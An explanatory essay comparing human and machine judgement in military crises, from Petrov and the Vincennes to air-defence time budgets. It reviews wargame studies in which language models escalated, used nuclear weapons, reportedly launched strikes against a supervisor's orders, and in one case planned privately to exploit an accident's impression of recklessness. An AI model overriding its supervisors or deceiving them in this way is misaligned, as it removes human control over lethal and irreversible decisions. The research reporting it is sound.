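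Petrov knew that the system was new and had flaws, and he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because the system was not supposed to be capable of such certainty. Chatham House also notes that Petrov was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and that he was on shift only because a colleague was ill. It estimates that he had eight to 15 minutes for checks. He took less than five, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said he had been at most 50 percent sure.

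Petrov's decision is the best-known case for human judgement, but in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms most of what he did was prediction, because he was working out whether to believe the computer. In the Los Angeles Times interview *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he said he had no time to think about whether he might start a world war.

Invented numbers can illustrate Petrov's reasoning about the missile count. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 10,000, an attack would certainly set off the alarm, and the satellites raised an alarm this serious by mistake on 1 night in 1,000. False alarms would then outnumber attacks by ten to one. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, the odds in favour of a false alarm rise 50-fold, to 500 to one. A programmer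 could have included this calculation, and Chatham House accepts that software could take the missile count into account, but nobody had included it. Petrov noticed a clue that the designers had not anticipated, which supports the claim that people doubt their instruments but is little evidence about values.

Some of his evidence was also weaker than it looked. He was reassured that ground radar had not confirmed the launch, but five minutes after a real launch the radars would have shown nothing either. Forden and colleagues put the radars' warning time at no more than 15 minutes, compared with perhaps 30 for the satellites.

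Podvig (2022), who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, praises Petrov's decision but thinks it did not prevent a war. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically, at least three layers of assessment stood above Petrov, and Soviet plans called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. On this account, the alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command preparing the forces to retaliate, though even that would have mattered in such a tense month.

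Less than four weeks earlier, other Soviet officers had misjudged an ambiguous contact. Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace on a night when an American spy plane had been flying nearby. The fighter pilot who followed it reported flashing lights, which spy planes don't normally show, but the controllers on the ground ordered him to fire, and all 269 people aboard died. The controllers were inferring intent from the political context, and the fear and suspicion of the time led them to the wrong conclusion.

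### A training tape at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went to their highest level of alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. After about six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and officials decided against retaliation. The false warning appeared because a technician had put a training tape into a live computer. NORAD took eight minutes in all to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

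Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, is the person most often associated with the incident. Unredacted (2012) quotes Robert Gates's account, in which an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he chose to wait for confirmation. The story may belong to a different false alarm, because the November one seems to have happened in the morning, when he would have already been awake.

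The NORAD officers needed less insight than Petrov did because they had a second source of information and consulted it. A program could follow the rule "take no action unless two different kinds of sensor agree" at least as faithfully as a person, who might be tempted to skip the step. The people in charge contributed a preference for reversible steps. In a 1980 memo that Time described, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that the automated parts of the warning system might well mislead, but that nobody would take irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information. An adversary can still notice reversible steps, though. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, found out about the November alarm and sent Carter a complaint.

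### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

In the *Vincennes* case, the cruiser's Aegis system correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending and picking up speed, and one had linked it to a code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. The captain fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran, and during that time the cruiser was also in a gunfight with Iranian boats.

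The captain knew that military aircraft also used the airport and that the plane was not answering his warnings, though most were sent on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't receive. He had intelligence that Iran might attack around the American holiday on 4 July, and he remembered the attack on the *Stark* a year earlier. Somebody in the control room suggested that the plane might be an airliner, but the captain fired two missiles. The Navy's inquiry found that the system had worked, and that under stress the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

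The Navy's explanation is close to confirmation bias, one of two diagnoses that the international lawyer Heller collects in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The other is undertrust, meaning that the crew relied too little on a machine that was right. This is a problem for anyone who takes Petrov as the model of an operator. He was right to disregard his computer's report, but the crew of the *Vincennes* killed 290 people after disregarding theirs. Doubting instruments helps only people who can tell when to do it, and that judgement seems to be much harder for those who think they're about to die.

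It doesn't follow that Aegis should have made the decision alone. Under the ship's procedures, anything flying out of Bandar Abbas began with the label "assumed enemy", and a program that gave enough weight to that label might have fired as well. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, had the same aircraft on his screens and correctly concluded that it was no threat.

The shooting did not widen the war. Many Iranian leaders believed it was deliberate, and within three weeks Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, perhaps partly out of fear that the United States was about to join in.

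### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after takeoff, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were on alert for American retaliation.

According to Iran's own investigation, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar properly, so a plane climbing away from Tehran's airport appeared to be flying towards the city from another direction. The operator could not reach his command centre. The rules required him to hold fire in that case, but he fired. An Iranian general said he had about ten seconds to decide. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the crash, found the official account incomplete, so the details deserve some caution.

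If the account is broadly right, the operator acted on a false picture because people had set up the radar badly. The political context made this worse, because he had good reason to expect a cruise missile that morning. The general who spoke of ten seconds commanded the force that had spared the American patrol plane seven months earlier, so an organisation that had shown deliberate restraint could still make this mistake.

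Iranian officials, as well as the operator, could have prevented the disaster. They knew for hours that they might come under attack, but they left the airspace open to airliners. They had plenty of time to make that decision and did not need radar to make it. Closing the airport until noon would have protected the passengers better than any additional judgement by the operator.

### The decisions nobody remembers

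People remember these four cases because they ended in disaster or looked as though they might. The many times an operator dismissed an odd reading left little record. Podvig remarks that false alarms happened all the time in the Soviet system. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser who commented on the 1979 alarm, as saying that such alerts "are not a rare occurrence". For ships and missile batteries, there is no figure for how many airliners nervous crews tracked and let pass, so nobody can work out how often people get these decisions right.

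Even a full count of past false alarms would not show how reliably people judge warnings. American officers held roughly 150 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats in the 18 months up to June 1980, and none of them ended in war. Even if these had been 150 independent tests, a perfect record would be compatible with an error rate of about 2 per cent, or two misjudged alarms a year. More importantly, none of the threats was real, so a system that labelled every alarm false would have matched the officers' record. The history of nuclear warning therefore contains no evidence about how often people would dismiss a genuine attack, which is the mistake that governments build such systems to avoid.

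The cases show that a person can catch an error that a system's designers never thought of, and that trained crews can misread a correct display. Four famous cases can't establish that people judge well when the danger is distant and badly when they fear for their own lives, even though all four fit that pattern.

### Heller's ordinary soldiers

Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised human who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and is not swayed by fear or anger, whereas real soldiers are tired, frightened and in a hurry. In one experiment he cites, operators of the Patriot air defence system judged aircraft that gave conflicting signs of being friendly or hostile. The same misleading information caused more errors when it appeared early in the track, because the operators anchored on their first impression. In another, officers trained in shipboard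 air defence worked through six realistic 18-minute scenarios. They gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions and neglected the reliability of its sources. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

Fatigue and fear make human judgement worse. Heller cites a study in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. He doubts that training can fix much of this, because attempts to train people out of such biases have mostly had disappointing results.

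Heller is persuasive about identifying targets under pressure, and the air defence experiments are uncomfortably similar to what happened aboard the *Vincennes*. But his conclusion goes further than his evidence. He compares actual soldiers with machines that he expects to exist eventually, so he avoids idealising the human but idealises the machine. A fair test would put current crews and current software through the same scenarios. He is also writing about compliance with the laws of war, where the task is often to recognise a combatant, and he offers no evidence that machines will be better at predicting how a rival government will react. He thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that, by reducing casualties, they may make it easier for democracies to go to war, a concern that better target recognition would not address.

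Heller also wants to keep people involved, but he wants them to decide beforehand, when they're rested and can argue with each other. They would choose lawful targets and certify that a weapon can handle the mission, which he calls certification rather than control. This fits the case of flight 752, where people could have made the useful decision hours earlier. It fits Petrov's case less well, because he caught something that the people who certified the satellites had missed.

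### Many captains or one program

One reply to Heller doesn't depend on people being good at these judgements. Different people make different mistakes, while copies of a program make the same one. Suppose that 20 ships in a crisis each pick up the same strange radar return, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for an attack and firing. If 20 captains decide independently, the average is one mistaken shot, and the chance that five or more fire is about 1 in 400. If all 20 ships run identical software and respond to the return in the same way, the average is still one mistaken shot, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 fire.

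Simultaneous mistakes are much more likely to cause escalation than isolated ones. A government can believe that one pilot blundered, as the United States did in the case of the *Stark*, but it is unlikely to believe that 20 ships all fired by mistake in the same minute. So a program shared by many ships could make fewer mistakes than human crews on average and still be more likely to start a war. An adversary who discovers which input fools the software can also cause the failure on purpose.

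The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how independently people judge. The captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, which is the kind of variety the argument relies on. But captains in one navy share training, doctrine and intelligence briefings, and a warning that the enemy will attack this weekend will make them all nervous at once. They may also read the output of the same software. The Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 had human crews, but shared a system for classifying targets.

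Engineers can also make machines more independent of one another. Chatham House reports that Petrov checked other satellites in the same network and that they agreed with the first, as they might if they shared a weakness. Forden and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union addressed this problem by adding a satellite in a different orbit, so that sunlight could not interfere with both views at once. A fleet could likewise require agreement between two programs built by separate teams on different data, although separate teams sometimes make the same mistake. Once engineers find a fault, they can correct it on every ship, whereas a captain who learns from a mistake will eventually retire. The correction would help in later crises, but not in one where all 20 ships had already fired.

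## How AI models and human experts behave in crisis wargames

People misjudge crises, but replacing them with machines makes sense only if the machines would do better. Since 2024 researchers have tried to find out by having language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, play national leaders or their advisers in imaginary crises. A few have given human experts the same crisis for comparison.

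These games are relevant to decision-support systems that draft options for a commander, and to any future weapon built around a language model. They don't test the weapons that armed forces now operate, such as the Phalanx gun, whose software does not reason about escalation. A navy can't use them to predict whether its missile defences will fire on a patrol plane.

### The games of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran 150 simulations without human players. In each, copies of one model governed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could send messages and take about three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without training in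 following instructions or avoiding harm. They ran ten simulations with each model from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

The researchers scored every action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary diplomacy, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A higher average score does not necessarily mean more violence. In simulations that started from a calm world, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without taking any violent action. Llama 2 averaged only 4.4, even though it used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons, because its nations took far fewer actions of any kind.

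All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's score rose most, from about 10 to 26 in the calm world, where 0.21 per cent of its actions were nuclear. Its nations took nearly 600 actions per game in total, so it averaged more than one nuclear action per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. The raw version of GPT-4 took nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

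An experiment without human players can't show that machines escalate more than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly. The conference version covered 107 national security experts, and the latest version covers 214, in 48 teams. The experts played American officials advising the president on a standoff between a US carrier group and a crowd of Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They recommended a response and set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The teams then planned how to respond to China's reaction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same briefing, and each simulated 80 games in the main comparison.

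For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers detected no difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The more capable models therefore seemed to resemble the experts less, though some differences may have gone undetected. The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

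About 65 per cent of the human expert teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive after the weapon misfired. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The difference between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

The researchers told some human teams that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on the teams' choices. Neither did how well the weapon's crew was trained. With 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but a weapon's reliability ought to have a larger effect than that on the rules for using it. The result should trouble anyone who relies on experts to set limits for autonomous weapons. The weapon's accuracy did not affect the models' choices either.

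Describing every simulated adviser as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, also did not significantly change the models' recommendations. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, even when prompted to argue. A commander who asks a model to simulate several advisers may therefore get the same opinion from all of them.

An AI model that tries to avoid confrontation can still end up in a war. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan game in which Americans playing China faced a US council made up of humans and, in a separate game, one run by AI. The AI council signalled that it wanted to minimise confrontation, and the China team attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two outlying Taiwanese island groups. The human council signalled that it was more willing to fight, and the China team backed down. One pair of games is weak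 evidence, and the American players may have misjudged how Chinese leaders think. Still, the method most of these studies use, counting each side's aggressive moves, would have rated the AI council as safer.

### Newer models, different answers

All of these models are now out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and others that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

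The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers against each other and against copies of themselves. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 or so possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne measured escalation by the highest level a player reached.

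Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That may be too high, because his measure counts every action above the tactical level, including a strategic nuclear threat, which involves no launch. Claude described that threat in its written reasoning as "staying below actual nuclear use". All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because the game's random accidents escalated a slightly less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

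The accidents also tested how models handle a malfunction, since only the side that had one knew it was unintended. Iraq admitted a mistake after the attack on the *Stark*, but in one game Gemini's private reasoning included a plan to hold on to territory by exploiting the impression of recklessness its accident had created.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether a game had a deadline. On a scale where 450 marks tactical nuclear use, its median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, decisions about firing a weapon nearly always have a deadline, and a navy that had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have concluded that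 the model was a restrained adviser.

The same model looked much milder in a different test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave single multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.2 and seven other models from American and Chinese developers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the team varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons or using them.

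Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random choice would have selected one of them 40 per cent of the time. The models therefore recommended nuclear options much less often than chance, though they still recommended threats fairly often.

The models also often gave different answers to the same prompt when only the order of the options changed. A model's five answers all matched on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This complicates the fear that 20 ships with identical software would all fire at once. Copies of a language model can share a bias without making the same choice every time, so perhaps eight of the 20 ships would fire, and nobody could predict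 which ones.

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe in War on the Rocks a series of wargames in which AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, through a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the two sides set their own aims and wrote their moves in their own words. They avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

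League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which feature of their design mattered. But their results differ too much from Payne's for luck to explain. If each game had a 95 per cent chance of nuclear use, even two games in a row without it would happen only once in 400 attempts. The difference must come from how the two teams set up their games or from the models they used.

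Two findings from 2024 have held up well in newer models: models differ a great deal from one another, and their escalation is hard to predict. Models again refuse to de-escalate in Payne's games, but not in League and Dawson's first two versions. How ready models are to use nuclear weapons seems to depend mostly on the test.

### Training data, wording and the menu

One explanation, which League and Dawson quote from Panda and Reddie, is that models learn from text that contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about backing down. Rivera and colleagues had suggested something similar, that scholars of international relations write mostly about how conflicts escalate.

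Training clearly makes some difference. In the calm scenario of the 2024 study, the raw version of GPT-4 took nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, while the finished version took none. Among the models that Jensen and colleagues tested, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both are Chinese, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to how it will answer. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because League and Dawson's players used nuclear weapons only after they were ordered to win.

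The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Jensen and colleagues found that models made nuclear recommendations 31 per cent of the time on average when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. That 21-point gap is wider than the 15-point gap between the models that made such recommendations most and least often. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, because their nuclear doctrines differ. Adding sentences that described a threat to the nation's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike changed the rate by at most about 8 points.

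Other experiments found that small changes to the prompt had strong effects. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight recent models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight chose escalation more often after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. In this study, escalation meant military posturing, economic pressure, harsh rhetoric or leaving an alliance, so the result is weak evidence about decisions to kill. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same imaginary conflict in different languages. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

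Instructions can even make a model more aggressive. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels more often. Avoiding escalation was one of those priorities, but it came third, after protecting American lives and the carrier group. In one of Payne's games, Claude's reasoning for a nuclear threat cited the prompt's statement that "this opportunity may not come again", which a person might have read as background.

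If wording causes escalation, better wording might reduce it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, running ten games under each condition. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.4 to 2.8. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

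That claim goes too far on the evidence of a single small model. The lower scores show that users can make the model less aggressive, but not that its judgement improved. A navy wants an adviser that can tell an attack from a bluff, and one that recommends restraint in both cases could lose the ship. An officer who can make a model less aggressive with about 50 words can presumably also make it more aggressive with a prompt of that length.

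The list of permitted actions may also distort the results. Including "full nuclear attack" may suggest that action to the model, and a fixed list can leave out a compromise that a diplomat would propose. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding the option "None of the above", with room for an alternative, to a sample of their prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics they proposed 40 alternatives, mostly combinations of the listed options or the same options with conditions attached, and only one included anything nuclear. For 28 of the 40, at least one of the two reviewers matched the alternative to the model's usual answer. The other 12 moved away from that answer, eight towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. A fixed list therefore shapes the answers, but it doesn't look like the main source of escalation, at least when models answer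 single questions.

### Human players don't face real consequences either

The stakes in a wargame are imaginary for human players as well as for models. League and Dawson say that games, unlike real life, give human players a strong bias towards action. The experts in Lamparth's study also chose from the same 21 actions as the models. If imaginary stakes and a fixed list of actions make the models' choices suspect, they make the experts' choices suspect too.

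Putting people and models through the same game is useful because both face the same menu of options and the same lack of consequences. These conditions may still affect the two groups differently. A model has nothing to lose in either a game or a real crisis, but a real crisis would add fear for an expert. Fear might make her more careful than she was in the game, or might lead her to see an attack that isn't there, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

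A model's behaviour may still depend on whether its prompt describes the situation as real. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Launching destroyed the opponent and won the game outright, so the rules rewarded the act being measured. A model that launches under those conditions may have a weak aversion to nuclear war, or it may just be playing the game well.

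Payne suggests that models lack the fear that has helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons. He also suggests that people may be less restrained than they seem. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and no crisis between nuclear powers has led to their use. Nobody knows what human leaders would do under pressure as severe as that in his games.

### More escalation or less predictability

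The games do not show that AI models escalate more than people. Of these studies, only the Lamparth study put a large number of experts and models in the same crisis. It found the models more aggressive in some respects and more cautious in others, but those models are now two years old. Payne's games had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues list a comparison with experts as future work.

For someone designing a weapon's controls, the more useful comparison is between an officer's decisions with and without a model's advice. In most published games, however, people and models don't work together. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), for example, NATO defence attachés played against an AI-run Russia in an imaginary Arctic crisis. Such a game can test whether software makes a believable opponent, but not whether the attachés would have decided better with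 a model on their own side. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, as do League and Dawson.

There is better evidence that models are hard to predict. GPT-5.2 was restrained in one set of games, reached the nuclear level in every game of another, and almost never recommended nuclear use when it answered single questions. Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model starts a war in one game out of 100, there is about a 90 per cent chance that ten trial games will all end peacefully.

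It is harder to say whether models are less predictable than people, because nobody has asked these experts the same question five times with the options shuffled. People also differ in their judgements, as the captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Sides* did about the same airliner. But a commander may have watched an officer through years of exercises, and that officer will probably behave much the same next month. A vendor can update a model overnight, and a new sentence in the model's instructions can change its advice.

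A navy that uses a model for advice should test the exact version it will use, with the objectives and deadlines it will face at sea, and ask each question many times. Officers have reason to distrust answers that vary, but they can't assume that consistent answers are safe. Of the eight models that Jensen and colleagues tested, Gemini was the most consistent on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

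## Whether a person has time to decide

The experts in Lamparth's wargame could discuss a crisis with teammates before answering, but an officer aboard a warship may have less than a minute. According to the speed objection, that is too little time for her to use what she knows about the other government, so involving her adds delay but no judgement. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon technology official, made a version of this argument in a podcast that SecurityWeek covered. He imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and doubted that a human operator could make out what he was shooting at.

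Some contacts leave an officer a few seconds and others leave her several minutes, so the objection has to be tested case by case.

### Working out the time budget

A time budget is the time a person has before the decision no longer matters. For something approaching a ship, a rough formula is:

*time budget = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − machine processing time*

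The minimum intercept range is the shortest distance at which the defence can still stop the contact. Processing time is how long the system takes to establish a track and prepare a shot. The three illustrative cases below assume a minimum range of 2 km and 10 seconds of processing.

| Contact | Speed | Detection range | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | about 67 seconds |
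| Faster missile | 900 m/s | 25 km | about 16 seconds |
| Unidentified aircraft | 100 m/s | 40 km | about 370 seconds |

The slower missile takes 77 seconds to cover the 23 km before it is too close to stop. Processing takes 10 of those seconds, which leaves a person 67 seconds to decide. Tripling the missile's speed cuts that time by more than three-quarters, because processing still takes 10 seconds.

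In practice, crews have even less time to decide. An interceptor flying at 900 m/s takes just over two seconds to reach a target 2 km away, so the crew has to launch it at least that long before the intercept. A crew that wants time for a second shot if the first misses has to decide much sooner.

In a CBS *60 Minutes* broadcast, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, the captain of the American destroyer *Mason* said that in the Red Sea he could see ballistic missiles from Yemen's Houthi militia one to two minutes before they arrived. He had 9 to 15 seconds of that to decide what to do, at most a quarter of the warning time. The rest was presumably needed to confirm the track, work out where the missile was heading and leave time for the interceptor to fly. Compared with that, 10 seconds for processing looks optimistic.

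The *Mason* and three other American warships had shot down more than a dozen of these missiles, so trained crews can evidently make some decisions in 9 to 15 seconds. But those crews were already under attack from a known enemy, and mostly had to decide whether a missile was coming at them. Even so, in December 2024, during the same campaign, the crew of the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook a US Navy fighter for an enemy missile and shot it down. The fighter's two crew members ejected and survived.

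### Notice, understand, consult, decide, act

In the time available, the officer has to notice the contact, understand what it is doing, consult anyone who knows more, decide, and act. Pressing a button takes well under a second, but understanding the situation takes longer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reports that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps less after about 7 seconds.

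One of the two studies that ARI cites for this is about driving. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their memory of the cars' positions stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of the cars' speeds relative to their own car were still improving at 20 seconds. That is discouraging for air defence, where much depends on movement. The *Vincennes* crew made its worst mistake about whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

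No comparable figure exists for judging how a rival government will interpret an attack. That probably takes much longer than placing cars on a road, and it often requires asking somebody. Suppose the officer needs 5 seconds to notice a contact, 15 to understand it, 30 to call headquarters and get an answer, and 5 to decide and act. The total of 55 seconds fits within the slower missile's 67 seconds but not the faster missile's 16. Even without the call, she would be 9 seconds short against the faster missile, and she wouldn't learn that the two governments agreed to talks this morning. Time pressure therefore removes the political part of her judgement first, while leaving her some chance of recognising a missile.

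The officer has even less time per decision when several contacts arrive at once. If eight contacts appear to be the slower missiles, she has about 8 seconds for each. She could use the full 67 seconds to make one decision about all eight, but then she may miss one that isn't a missile. Software is less limited by the number of targets. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, notes that Russia's S-400 air defence system can reportedly engage more than 36 targets simultaneously. A person deciding on 36 targets separately in 67 seconds would have less than 2 seconds for each.

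Having plenty of time does not guarantee a good decision either. Iran Air 655 was shot down seven minutes after takeoff, which is close to the 370 seconds for the unidentified aircraft. Korean Air Lines flight 007 first entered Soviet airspace nearly two hours before a fighter shot it down.

ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exemptions for urgent defence and a waiver for commanders. The faster missile would come 4.5 km closer during a 5-second wait, so the exemption for urgent defence makes sense. But the rule would then apply mainly to attacks where 5 seconds make almost no difference and the officer could usually have far longer. ARI says that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts 10 seconds or less. By that standard, a 5-second minimum does not ensure a real decision,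 and ARI presents it only as a precondition for one.

### Late approvals and late vetoes

If an officer runs out of time, a system that needs her approval doesn't fire, which may lose the ship, while a system she only supervises does fire, which may destroy an airliner. The harm her delays cause depends on how many of the contacts are missiles. Suppose the software labels 100 approaching contacts as hostile, and she always reaches the right answer but is too late for one in five. If 90 of the contacts are missiles and 10 are innocent aircraft, approval leaves the ship undefended against 18 missiles, while supervision lets the system shoot down two aircraft. If only 10 are missiles, approval leaves the ship undefended against two, and supervision lets the system shoot down 18 aircraft.

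Supervision also gives her less time than the formula suggests. An approver can use the whole 67 seconds because nothing happens until she acts, but a supervisor gets none of them if the system fires as soon as it is ready. Designers can make the system wait, but each second of waiting leaves one less for a second shot. Crews can order some missiles to destroy themselves in flight, which gives the supervisor slightly longer to veto the attack, but they can't call back a gun's bullets. The Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at aircraft and missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), so a supervisor who takes one second to react to a mistake has let it fire 75 rounds.

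### How existing defences use their modes

Most air defence systems let crews switch between approval and supervision, as the Phalanx does. Even in the Phalanx's manual mode, the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, so the operator only decides whether to fire.

According to SIPRI, the Phalanx identifies a threat by checking whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun ignores anything outside a speed range that the crew can adjust. Close-in guns like this seldom carry the electronic equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. They are a last resort, and SIPRI assumes that they normally operate under human supervision. In the Red Sea, one American destroyer used its gun on a cruise missile about a mile away. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers that mile in a little over 5 seconds.

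Aegis, which also controls a ship's longer-range missiles, lets its crew write rules beforehand. *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, calls these rules "doctrine statements" and says they set automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. According to SIPRI, navies reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

The army's Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome also have both modes, and SIPRI says the choice depends on the threat, how close it is and the circumstances. Iron Dome predicts where each incoming rocket will land and assesses whether it is worth intercepting, which reduces the number of shots anyone has to consider. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis are for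 raids large enough to overwhelm their operators. Crews can quickly take back control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Switching modes creates its own risk, because a crew can be wrong about which mode it is in. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any attack. Days later, a tactical director ordered launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare. The order allowed the system to fire automatically, and it shot down a US Navy fighter, killing the pilot. The director had either never learned what the order would do or forgotten it under pressure, and he wrongly believed the system was waiting for approval. ARI takes its account of the incident from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, who spent decades studying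 how soldiers work with such systems.

Active protection systems on tanks, which shoot at incoming rockets and missiles, must fire too quickly for a person to approve or veto each shot. SIPRI cites a report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. The crew can only switch the system on and off.

### Decisions that allow more time

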